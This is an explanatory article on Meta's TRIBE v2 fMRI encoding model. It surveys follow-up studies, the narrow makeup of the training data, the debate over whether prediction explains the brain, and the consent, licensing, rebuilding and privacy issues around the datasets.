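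Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran the model in reverse. They started from random patterns and changed them step by step to find the picture *x* that most strongly activates a chosen region *A* compared with the rest of the cortex, *B*:

$$\max_x\;\left[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{v\in A}\hat{y}_v(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{v\in B}\hat{y}_v(x)\right]$$

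Bladon and Bent also added a small penalty against very fine texture. After 3,000 steps, the pictures for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for MT, an area that responds to movement, looked like streaks of motion blur, though the pictures were still. From V1 to V4, four successive stages of visual processing, the patterns became larger and more complex. The pictures for the place area contained only straight lines, which they declined to interpret as buildings or landscapes.

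The researchers judged the pictures by eye and replaced one of the five face pictures in their main figure with the clearest one they had produced. The numbers show less separation between early visual areas than the pictures suggest. The picture made for V2 activated V1 slightly more than V2, and the one made for V3 activated V4 more than V3.

The best optimised face picture activated the predicted face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face (0.339 versus 0.080). This comparison uses only one photograph, but it shows that the optimisation exploits whatever raises the model's output. The pictures show what the model responds to, but nobody has yet tested them on volunteers in a scanner.

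Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found clearer limits. In a real brain, neighbouring points in the early visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and the left half of the field activates the right side of the brain. The primary auditory cortex contains a similar map of pitch. Strawa showed the model the checkerboards, moving dots and tones that researchers use to find such maps. To check the method, he first ran it on a simple stand-in model with the maps built in:

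| Measure | TRIBE v2 | Stand-in with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the opposite side of the visual field (effect size) | 0.05 | 2.73 |
| Match with the known map of visual angle (correlation) | −0.02 | 0.997 |
| Spread of preferred pitch in the auditory cortex (octaves) | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Response to moving over still dots in MT and its neighbour (effect size) | 4.31 | 3.95 |

TRIBE v2 didn't reproduce the visual map or the pitch map, but it located the response to motion correctly. The motion area covers 0.42% of the cortex but contained 22% of the vertices that responded most to movement. This share fell to about 11% when Strawa removed the silent audio track from the videos, so even a silent track can change the predictions.

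The missing visual map is unsurprising because Meta averages the video embeddings over the whole picture before they reach the network, and more scans wouldn't change that. The missing pitch map is harder to explain because the sound isn't averaged in a comparable way. The training data consist mostly of speech and film soundtracks, which may not separate the pitches well enough. The primary auditory cortex also has only about 45 vertices on Meta's mesh, so a faint map could be too small to detect.

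In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) simulated a published experiment in which 20 people looked at bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. The experiment found 14 places in the cortex where one type of chart produced a stronger response. The model predicted a stronger response to the same type in 11 of them.

Guessing would produce 11 or more matches about 3% of the time if the 14 results were independent. They aren't, because some of the places are close together and two of the experiments' charts are similar, so the evidence is weaker than that. The model was right in seven of the eight places in the visual cortex and four of the six elsewhere, where most of the predicted differences were tiny. It was wrong about the left parietal lobe, which helps process spatial information.

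The original volunteers also answered a question about each chart, but Nasirzadeh Orang and While found no straightforward way to give TRIBE v2 a task. Their simulation could therefore test only the response to looking at a chart. The model also returns the same prediction every time, so it provides no measure of how much real people would vary.

### Predicting what people remember and replay

The other two studies tested whether predicted brain activity helps forecast behaviour. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, used it to predict how well people remember short videos. The important comparison was with embeddings from V-JEPA 2, the video model that TRIBE v2 uses, because converting them into brain activity adds nothing if they work just as well on their own.

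The results depended on the collection of videos. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual memorability:

| Collection | Clips | Predicted brain activity | V-JEPA 2 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | 499 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | 820 | 0.415 | 0.368 |

Rodrigues expected the brain predictions to do better on Memento10k, but they did worse. This is more surprising because the BoldMoments clips in TRIBE v2's training data come from Memento10k. The advantage on VideoMem held up in several checks, but the comparison may not be quite fair, because the embeddings may come from a smaller and weaker version of V-JEPA 2 than the one in TRIBE v2. Rodrigues describes embeddings of 1,024 numbers, whereas TRIBE v2's version produces 1,408.

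Sahu and Pandey tried to predict which moments of a YouTube video people replay. They ran TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 videos and summarized the strength of the predicted response across the whole cortex as one number per second. They compared these numbers with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, after correcting for viewers' general tendency to replay certain parts of a video, such as the beginning.

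The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack alone gave 0.040. A more elaborate method that learned from the other videos seemed to reach 0.47, but so did a control that ignored the predicted brain activity and used only the average replay curve. The researchers also fitted their own encoding models to the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers to test whether people replay the moments at which different brains respond alike, but this did not predict replays either.

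These results are a good reason not to use TRIBE v2 to predict which moments of a video people will replay, but they are weak evidence of how accurately it predicts brain activity. Even a perfect prediction of the average brain response might not reveal which scenes people want to see again. Earlier studies that forecast popularity from real scans often relied on the nucleus accumbens, a deep region involved in reward, but the released model predicts only the cortex.

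## Which people, stimuli and activities the recordings leave out

Meta trained TRIBE v2 on fMRI recordings from 25 healthy adults who lay still in a scanner while they watched videos or listened to stories in English. The recordings include no children, no patients and nothing like two people having an argument. People can still apply the model's predictions to such cases, and the output won't show that they fall outside the training data, because it includes no measure of uncertainty.

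### The 25 people in the training data

| Dataset | People | Sex | Age | Speech in the material | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | 4 | drawn from three women and three men | adults | English | Montreal |
| BoldMoments | 10 | six women, four men | 27 on average | none | MIT and Freie Universität Berlin |
| Lebel2023 | 8 | three women, five men | 21 to 34 | English | Austin, Texas |
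| Wen2017 | 3 | three women | 22 to 25 | none | Purdue University, Indiana |

The sexes are fairly balanced among the 25 training participants. Twelve of the 21 people outside Montreal were women. CNeuroMod's *Neural Modelling*, a summary of the Montreal project, lists three women and three men. Meta used four of those six, so 13 to 15 of the 25 were women. The 21 people outside Montreal were mostly in their twenties or early thirties.

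The speech in the training data is English. Montreal is a largely French-speaking city, so English may be a second language for some of the four volunteers who watched *Friends* there. If so, TRIBE v2 learned about the brain's response to English dialogue partly from people who work a little harder to follow it.

The Montreal volunteers are also unusually committed. According to CNeuroMod, they had a scan every week from 2018 to 2023. Few people have the time or patience for that, and some can't have MRI scans at all, such as people with certain metal implants or severe claustrophobia.

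The 695 test participants are more varied, though still healthy adults. Ages range from 18 to 58 in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database and from 18 to 53 in Narratives, but only from 22 to 35 in the Human Connectome Project. The 35 Chinese listeners in Le Petit Prince, 5% of the test group, are the only volunteers scanned outside North America and Europe.

d'Ascoli and colleagues report no separate scores by age or sex, so TRIBE v2 could be less accurate for a 55-year-old than for a 25-year-old without anyone noticing. The information for a first check already exists. According to NITRC's *Narratives*, the download page for that collection, the files include each listener's age, gender and comprehension score.

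### What a "typical" response means

The unseen-subject layer predicts an average response, and for films with dialogue it learns that average almost entirely from the four people in Montreal. Four people are too few to reflect how common a trait is. Suppose one person in ten processes language mainly in the right half of the brain instead of the left. The chance that none of the four does is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If one of them does, people with the trait make up a quarter of the group instead of a tenth.

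For example, a spot in the left half of the brain might respond to speech with a strength of 1 in most people and 0 in the exceptions, for a true average of 0.9. A model that weights four people equally would learn a strength of 1 if none of them is an exception and 0.75 if one is. With 25 equally weighted people, the chance of including no exceptions would fall to 7%.

The average response can also be one that nobody has. If 60% of viewers respond to a scene with +1 and 40% with −1, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.2. This could happen with political speeches, horror films or anything else that divides an audience.

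When tested on new people in London, Princeton and Minnesota, TRIBE v2's predictions matched the group averages better than most individual recordings did, so the model must have learned more than the peculiarities of the four Montreal participants. This is good evidence that its predictions extend to other healthy adults watching films or listening to stories, as those groups did.

It is much weaker support for medical use. Jean-Rémi King, one of the model's creators, tells IBM Think's *The brain in the machine* that he hopes for earlier detection of neurological disorders and treatments better matched to the patient. To decide whether a patient's response *y* is abnormal, a doctor would need to know how far it lies from the healthy average relative to the normal spread between people:

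$$z = \frac{y-\hat{y}}{\sigma}$$

TRIBE v2 estimates the average response, *ŷ*, but not how much healthy people vary around it, *σ*. A difference of 2 from the average would be unusual if *σ* were 0.5, but not if it were 3. Researchers would also need recordings from patients to find out which differences indicate a disorder.

### What the volunteers saw and heard

About 60% of the training hours are film and television with sound, mostly *Friends*, an American sitcom from the 1990s and early 2000s. The rest is split almost evenly between spoken stories and short clips without speech.

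The recordings leave out most of what people watch and listen to, including news broadcasts, video calls, football matches and music on its own. The BoldMoments clips were chosen to avoid upsetting content and overlaid text, both of which are common on social media.

None of the 25 volunteers was given a reading task. The text in TRIBE v2 is a transcript of speech the volunteers heard, although IBM Think describes the data as including people "processing text".

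The AI models that produce the embeddings partly make up for this narrow range because they were trained on far more material. V-JEPA 2 can represent a football match even though no volunteer watched one. But TRIBE v2 still has to learn from the brain scans how each feature relates to brain activity, and it can't separate the effects of features that always occur together in the stimuli.

The audience laughter in *Friends* is a good example. Suppose that *j* is 1 when someone makes a joke, *l* is 1 when the audience laughs, and the model predicts

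$$\hat{y} = w_j\,j + w_l\,l$$

Suppose a model predicts the brain's response using one weight for jokes and one for laughter. If every joke in the training data comes with laughter and the measured response is 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a joke without laughter, however, the first pair predicts a response of 1 and the second predicts 0. A few jokes without laughter would show which pair is right, but more episodes of *Friends* would not. *The Wolf of Wall Street* has plenty of such jokes, though the volunteers spent far more time watching *Friends* than films.

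### Lying still and watching

Volunteers in the recordings Meta used for training watched or listened, and the only other thing any of them did was press a button when a cross darkened. Nobody spoke, made a decision that mattered or moved around. Someone listening to a *Moth* story has no reason to prepare a reply or judge when to speak, as a listener in a conversation does.

The training data covers a narrower range of tasks than Stéphane d'Ascoli's description suggests. He told IBM Think that TRIBE is the first brain encoding model trained "across modalities, brain areas, subjects and tasks". The same picture can produce different brain activity depending on whether someone is memorising it, counting the people in it or just looking. TRIBE v2 has no input for the viewer's goal, and its training data would give it little chance to learn how that goal changes brain activity.

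The model also has no input for what the viewer already knows, so it predicts the same brain response to an episode whether the viewer is seeing it for the first time or the fifth.

When people watch television, their eyes jump several times a second, and each jump changes what reaches the visual cortex. CNeuroMod lists eye tracking and skin conductance, which rises with arousal, among its recordings, but TRIBE v2 uses neither.

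The Montreal project has up to 200 hours of brain recordings per volunteer, about three times what Meta used. The recordings include memory tasks, emotion tasks and video games. Boyle (2025) explains that the project covers so many activities because the brain constantly combines specialised processes and switches between them. The narrower range of activities in TRIBE v2's training data is therefore partly due to which recordings Meta chose.

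### Which limits Meta's researchers acknowledge

d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps in their paper, but mostly the ones that apply to nearly all research of this kind. They don't list the gaps specific to their own training set:

| Limit | Among the limits in the paper's discussion? |
|---|---|
| The model treats the brain as a passive observer | yes, as "a more fundamental limitation" |
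| No touch, smell or balance | yes |
| No child development or illness | yes |
| fMRI can't follow neurons from one millisecond to the next | yes |
| Too little of the world's diversity | briefly, as a goal for later work |
| Four people supply most of the training hours | no |
| One sitcom supplies almost half of them | no |
| All the speech in training is English | no |
| No reading task | no |

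In discussing diversity, d'Ascoli and colleagues cite "The weirdest people in the world?", a 2010 paper by Joseph Henrich and others. It warns against drawing conclusions about all humans from studies of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The participants in the training set closely fit that description.

### Would more recordings help explain the brain?

Filling these gaps would probably improve the model's predictions, but neuroscientists disagree about whether better predictions would help them understand the brain.

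On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. According to The Transmitter, they debate how much a model that predicts accurately can help explain the brain, and whether such an explanation has to include the body. They planned to discuss the topic again four days later at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience.

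Both had worked on the question before. Brunton is the first author of *The digital sphinx* (2026), which describes a deliberately absurd simulation. Her team connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, which shows that a flexible enough trained network can produce realistic behaviour from the wrong biology, without explaining anything about worms or flies.

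TRIBE v2 has a similar structure, with large trained layers that predict brain activity from the embeddings of ordinary AI models. The similarity is limited, because Meta tests its predictions on new people and doesn't present Llama 3.2 as a model of the brain's wiring. But it is still a good reason not to treat an accurate prediction as evidence that the brain processes language the way Llama does.

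*Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, which discusses a series of talks, reports that Mineault proposed using models of this kind as research tools, to run simulated experiments and generate hypotheses about perception, thought and behaviour. In the same discussion, the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias adds that researchers can run unlimited experiments on a digital copy of a brain and study its inner workings with the methods they use on other AI systems.

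The scientists interviewed by IBM Think are divided in a similar way. Karl Friston of University College London takes the strongest position, arguing that large generative models "by construction" can't advance our understanding of the brain, because understanding means explaining. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania says that confusing the ability to predict with the ability to understand is a central misconception.

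Takuya Ito of IBM Research compares large AI models to a new imaging technology. He thinks the models help researchers form hypotheses faster, but someone still has to test those hypotheses in the laboratory. His colleague Stanislaw Wozniak finds the models useful for discovering patterns in datasets too large to search by hand, but warns that they perform much worse than brains in unfamiliar situations.

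Friston's objection seems too strong if he means it to cover every use of such a model. A microscope doesn't explain anything either, but biologists learn a lot with one. Ito's more modest claim is easier to defend, though it depends on the model correctly predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. So far, Meta has tested the model only on known results.

One of Meta's findings shows how hard it is to get from prediction to explanation. d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 on text, sound or video alone and compared each version with the full model, using data from the four Montreal volunteers. The full model scored up to 50% higher than the best single-input version around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. They conclude that the full model captures interactions between the senses.

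But the gain doesn't require any interaction. Suppose that the predictable part of the signal is the sum of *k* independent responses of equal strength, one for each input. A model with a single input can then predict only one of them, and the correlations compare as

$$\frac{r_{\text{all}}}{r_{\text{one}}} = \sqrt{k}$$

The gain is 41% for two inputs and 73% for three. A spot where separate groups of neurons respond to pictures, sounds and words, without influencing each other, could therefore produce a 50% gain. To detect an interaction, researchers would have to present sound alone, pictures alone and both together, and check whether the combined response differs from the sum of the two separate responses.

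d'Ascoli and colleagues also looked for the main patterns in the model's output layer. The top five resembled well-known brain networks, including the language network and the default mode network, which is active when the mind wanders. This is less informative than it sounds, because similar networks appear in ordinary fMRI recordings, even from people at rest. A layer fitted to fMRI data would probably reproduce them however the rest of the model worked.

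The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that a predictive algorithm can exploit accidental correlations and then fail when somebody intervenes in a system. According to the essay, finding causes requires measuring and manipulating the system's parts, which purely predictive approaches can't replace. Serre and Pavlick (2025) likewise argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* that predictive success doesn't guarantee scientific understanding.

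Others are more optimistic about scale. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* calls for large datasets that span species, brain regions and experimental conditions, with recordings from natural, uncontrolled settings. *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter, suggests that pooling data should work because the collective activity of neurons follows patterns that are shared between individuals and often similar across related tasks. But it also says neuroscientists can't tell in advance which tasks will share these patterns.

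The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Another thousand hours of people watching sitcoms would still not show which brain responses come from the jokes and which from the laughter. Recording people as they do different tasks, or presenting the same material with one element removed, would help both to predict brain responses and to explain them.

### What newer datasets would add

Ito tells IBM Think that the cost and difficulty of measuring brains are a central constraint on the field. Several projects are nevertheless collecting or combining recordings that could fill some of the gaps:

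| Dataset | People | Hours | Hours per person | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE v2 training set, for comparison | 25 | 452 | 18 | |
| Courtois NeuroMod, all recordings | 6 | up to 1,200 | up to 200 | memory, emotion and video games |
| Spacetop | 101 | 606 | 6 | six tasks as well as films |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project (planned) | about 100 | about 14,000 | about 140 | active tasks and millisecond timing |
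| Open-fMIND | 11,379 | 6,044 | 0.5 | many more people |

*Spacetop* (2025) already has more scanning time than TRIBE v2's whole training set, spread over four times as many people. Each person watched films for two of their six hours, which adds up to about 200 hours across all participants. Training on those hours would make the model's prediction of the typical response to films depend much less on four people. The remaining hours could show how the same people's brains respond during tasks.

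The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project team wants to record about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years. That is 31 times as many hours as Meta's training set, and about twice as many per person as Meta had from each Montreal volunteer. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

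The project's first set of experiments goes beyond passive viewing by asking participants to direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, as well as watch and listen to natural scenes, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). Nine more sets will each add another area of mental life.

The team will use two kinds of scanner, one after the other. The first, a 7-tesla MRI machine, locates activity to within about a millimetre. The second, OPM-MEG, measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce and can track activity from one millisecond to the next. Its wearable sensors allow more natural movement than older MEG systems.

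The 14,000 hours cover both methods, so fMRI will make up only part of them. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes that a model fitted to both, and to people's behaviour, will reach a level of detail that now requires electrodes inside the skull. It presents this as a hypothesis, which would be hard to confirm without recordings from such electrodes. The team plans to share its data and models with researchers worldwide.

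Open-fMIND has 11,379 people, 455 times as many as TRIBE v2's training set, which would make it much better for studying how brains differ. Its recordings total 6,044 hours, 13 times as many as TRIBE v2's, although the two totals aren't directly comparable. The average person contributes only 32 minutes, too little to fit a personal output layer like the ones in TRIBE v2.

Open-fMIND also averages the signal within brain regions, while Meta kept 20,484 separate points on the cortex. If a collection divides the cortex into 400 regions, an hour of its data has about a fiftieth as many values as an hour of Meta's. Scores on these regions, like scores on TRIBE v1's parcels, aren't comparable with scores on single points. Averaging also permanently removes detail. If half of a region becomes more active during a scene and the other half becomes less active by the same amount, the average doesn't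 change.

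## Consent, licences and rebuilding the dataset

Meta released the trained TRIBE v2 model and its training code, but not the combined collection of brain scans. Anyone who wants to rebuild the training set has to gather the recordings from their original sources, under the terms each laboratory chose.

### Terms for the training scans

Meta's code includes a loader for each of the four training datasets. A loader is a short program that finds the scans on a computer and matches them with the right film or story. The loaders also show where most of the material comes from, and three of them name a licence:

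| Dataset | Source of the scans | Source of the films, clips or stories | Licence named in the loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | the project's own repositories | video files from the Algonauts contest repository | none |
| BoldMoments | OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain scans | a separate MIT website | CC0 |
| Lebel2023 | OpenNeuro | the same download as the scans | CC0 |
| Wen2017 | no download address, only a link to the paper | the same folder as the scans | "CC-BY 0" |

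CC0 is a Creative Commons waiver that a dataset's creators use to give up their copyright in the data. Anyone, including companies, can then copy it, merge it with other data, train a model on it or sell it, without asking permission or giving credit.

"CC-BY 0" isn't a real licence. It is probably a mix-up of CC0 and CC BY, which requires users to give credit. Both allow commercial use, so the error matters little to a company. But these labels are only Meta's notes, and the terms that apply are on each dataset's download page.

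The Courtois NeuroMod loader also mentions a CC BY licence, but only for the paper about the Algonauts contest. Courtois NeuroMod's *Access to Data*, an older guide to the project's files, describes a stricter procedure for the scans, in which a user access committee had to approve each applicant before the data manager handed out download keys. The procedure may have changed since, and contestants had their own repository. Closer control would make sense because very long recordings of a few people are harder to keep anonymous.

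Repeating Meta's tests on the other 695 people would also require the four test datasets, each with its own terms. The Human Connectome Project's data can involve more paperwork than a CC0 download. For example, Dartmouth College's brain imaging centre (DBIC) requires users to sign a data use agreement for its local copy of the project's scans of young adults at rest. The film scans that Meta used may have different terms.

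### What the volunteers could have foreseen

A licence covers what other people may do with the files, but the volunteers' consent depends on the forms they signed, which might allow sharing with anyone, only with researchers, or only for a certain kind of study. If a laboratory published scans more widely than its volunteers had agreed to, a CC0 label wouldn't fix that. In describing the datasets, d'Ascoli and colleagues cover the participants, the material and the scanners, but not consent.

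Even people who agreed to unrestricted sharing can foresee some uses better than others. Lebel2023 and Wen2017 used their recordings to build models that predict brain activity. TRIBE v2 does the same on a larger scale, so it is close to the purpose for which those 11 people were scanned.

Meta's use of the scans is further from the research the test volunteers took part in. The Human Connectome Project set out to study how the brain is connected, and the Princeton laboratories recorded the first Narratives scans in 2011, six years before researchers introduced the transformer. A volunteer who listened to a story that year might have expected other neuroscientists to reuse the scan, but could hardly have expected Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, to test a general model of the brain with it. They also couldn't have guessed that strangers would use that model to try to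 predict which moments of a YouTube video people replay, as Sahu and Pandey did.

None of this shows that Meta broke any terms. Broad permission is useful to science because nobody has to predict every later use, but it also means that volunteers can't know every way their data might be used when they consent.

Scans are also difficult to withdraw once they have been shared. Nobody can revoke a CC0 waiver, and a laboratory that takes scans offline can't recall existing copies. Meta could retrain TRIBE v2 without the data from one of its 25 training participants in about a day, but it couldn't retrieve copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

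### The licence on the model

Meta released the paper, the weights and the code under the CC BY-NC licence, which requires credit and rules out uses aimed mainly at commercial gain. Because the restriction depends on the use rather than the user, a company may study the model in non-commercial research, but a university laboratory may not sell the model's predictions to advertisers.

Meta's Hugging Face page for the model, *tribev2*, briefly listed the licence as CC BY, which allows commercial use. Meta corrected this on 27 March, a day after the announcement, which had given the non-commercial licence.

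The model's terms are therefore stricter than those of much of the data behind it. Anyone may sell a product based on CC0 scans, but selling one based on TRIBE v2 requires Meta's permission. Meta's licence does not restrict Meta, because a licence binds only the people who receive the work. CC0 allows these stricter terms because it puts no conditions on what people make from the data.

### The dataset Meta didn't release

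A merged dataset would have been fairly small. At four bytes for each cortical point and second, the processed training recordings take up

$$20{,}484 \times 1{,}625{,}760 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 133 \text{ GB}$$

The embeddings for about 85 hours of distinct material would add at most 27 GB. With these two sets of files, other researchers could train the network without processing any scans or owning any episodes of *Friends*. But Meta may not have been free to share all of the files. Courtois NeuroMod's access rules might not allow others to pass on its scans, and the studios might object to Meta publishing embeddings made from their films.

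Meta instead offers NeuralFetch, a tool that collects data from the original sources. According to Meta's *NeuralFetch*, the tool connects to 12 public repositories, including OpenNeuro, and returns every dataset in the same format. It is part of the software behind *NeuralBench* (2026), Meta's system for comparing AI models on brain recordings. NeuralFetch's code has the permissive MIT licence, but third-party content keeps its own terms, according to the tool's download page, *neuralfetch*.

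This approach keeps each laboratory in control of its data. If a volunteer withdraws and the laboratory removes the scans, later users won't receive them. The drawback is that two people who run the same code a year apart may get different data.

### What a rebuilder has to obtain

Meta's guide to the published code, *TRIBE v2*, lists three steps for training from scratch: setting the folder paths, logging in to Hugging Face and starting the run. The recordings must already be in place. In a public copy of the code, all four loaders stop with an error if a user tries to download anything through them. Meta's *Explore Brain Datasets*, the catalogue for *NeuralFetch*, provides a working download command for the datasets it lists. However, the command fetches the files as the source repository stores them, and some still need processing.

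A rebuilder needs to obtain or prepare the following:

- **Courtois NeuroMod scans at full resolution.** The contest repository isn't enough, because its scans are already averaged into 1,000 regions. The released model's settings call for the full images, which the loader expects in separate folders.
- **The *Friends* episodes and the four films.** The loader expects the same video files that contestants used, along with their timed transcripts.
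- **The BoldMoments clips**, which are not in the same place as the scans.
- **Processed Lebel2023 scans.** Meta ran fMRIPrep on these recordings itself and didn't publish the result with the model.
- **Access to Llama 3.2.** Users have to request it on Hugging Face and then log in with a personal access token. The model has its own licence, separate from the one on TRIBE v2.

Copyright is the most awkward part, because a laboratory can waive its rights in the scans it made, but *Friends* and *The Wolf of Wall Street* belong to film and television companies. The *Moth* stories and the YouTube clips pose the same problem on a smaller scale, even where they come in the same download as CC0 scans. Whether someone may train a model on such material without the owner's permission depends on the country, and the terms for the scans don't settle it.

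Episodes bought on disc aren't a safe substitute for the original files. Some European DVDs play American programmes about 4% faster, so the last line of a five-minute segment would come about 12 seconds early. That is more than twice the five-second shift that Meta applies to account for the slow blood response. The volunteers also saw the episodes in slightly overlapping segments, so anyone rebuilding the dataset would have to cut the episodes at exactly the same points.

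### Where the instructions conflict

Someone with all the files would still have to choose between conflicting preprocessing instructions. For Lebel2023, the comments in the loader list the program DeepPrep and the template MNI152NLin6Asym, while d'Ascoli and colleagues report using fMRIPrep and MNI152NLin2009cAsym.

A second conflict, over how BoldMoments is split, could affect the scores. The paper describes keeping the dataset creators' split between training and test clips, so that no clip appears in both. But the released settings hold out a tenth of every dataset, and the public copy of the code splits BoldMoments by recording, not by clip. Because all ten people saw every training clip three times, nearly every clip in a random tenth of the recordings also appears in a recording used for training.

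The model could then score well on BoldMoments partly because the same clips were in its training data. If Meta also used this split for the published results, the BoldMoments scores in the paper are too high. The tests on the 695 new people wouldn't have this problem. Anyone rebuilding the dataset should split it by clip, as the paper describes.

Rebuilding the test set would take more programming, because the public code has rules for dividing all four test datasets but no loaders for them.

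### Computing time

D'Ascoli and colleagues used V100 GPUs, a type of chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, for both steps:

| Step | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 128 | 24 | 3,072 |
| Training | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | | | **3,096** |

Computing the embeddings on a single V100 would take 128 days. At an assumed rental price of one dollar per GPU-hour, this would cost about $3,100, much less than 451.6 hours of scanning. These figures don't include processing the Lebel2023 scans.

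The video model probably accounts for much of the computation. It takes in a new four-second clip every half-second, so it processes each moment of a film eight times. The training material includes about 68 hours of distinct video, or roughly 490,000 overlapping clips of 64 frames each.

The released settings also list a fourth AI model, DINOv2, which analyses still images, but anyone rebuilding the dataset can skip it because the settings select only text, sound and video for training. Meta reserved 20 processor cores and 128 GB of memory alongside the GPU for the training run. The guide to the code has separate commands for the cortex and the deeper regions, so reproducing both sets of predictions takes at least two training runs, though the embeddings can be reused.

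Using the finished model is much cheaper. Brain Encoding Response Generator recommends a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory.

### What can identify a volunteer

A detailed anatomical scan of the head shows the face as well as the brain. Software can turn the scan into a three-dimensional portrait, which someone could compare with photographs online. Laboratories therefore usually remove the face before publishing these scans. The files can also contain a scan date or a date of birth unless someone deletes this information.

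Other details can identify a person even when the images don't. Courtois NeuroMod scanned the same six people in Montreal for years, so their friends and colleagues may well know they took part. According to a comment in the Lebel2023 loader, one of the eight volunteers has poor eyesight. An acquaintance might recognise that person from this detail together with their age, sex and city.

Mapping the scans to fsaverage5 removes the face, the skull and the individual shape of the brain, and leaves a table of activity over time. Nobody could recognise a person by looking at this table, but researchers can often match two recordings of the same person, because people differ in which parts of their cortex tend to show activity rising and falling together. Putting every signal on the same scale, as Meta did, doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the correlations between points unchanged.

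Someone would need a second, named scan of the same person to identify a processed recording this way. Few people outside hospitals and research laboratories have one, so the risk is small today, but it would grow if brain scans became more common. Whether the volunteers can be identified also matters legally, because European data protection law covers information about identifiable people but not truly anonymous data, and some of the test volunteers were scanned in London and France.

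The released model probably reveals much less about any individual, because its file appears to contain no output layers specific to individual volunteers. Anyone who retrains TRIBE v2 will have all 25 of these layers. Each one maps in detail how one volunteer's cortex responds to pictures, sounds and words, so publishing it would reveal more about that person than Meta's release does.
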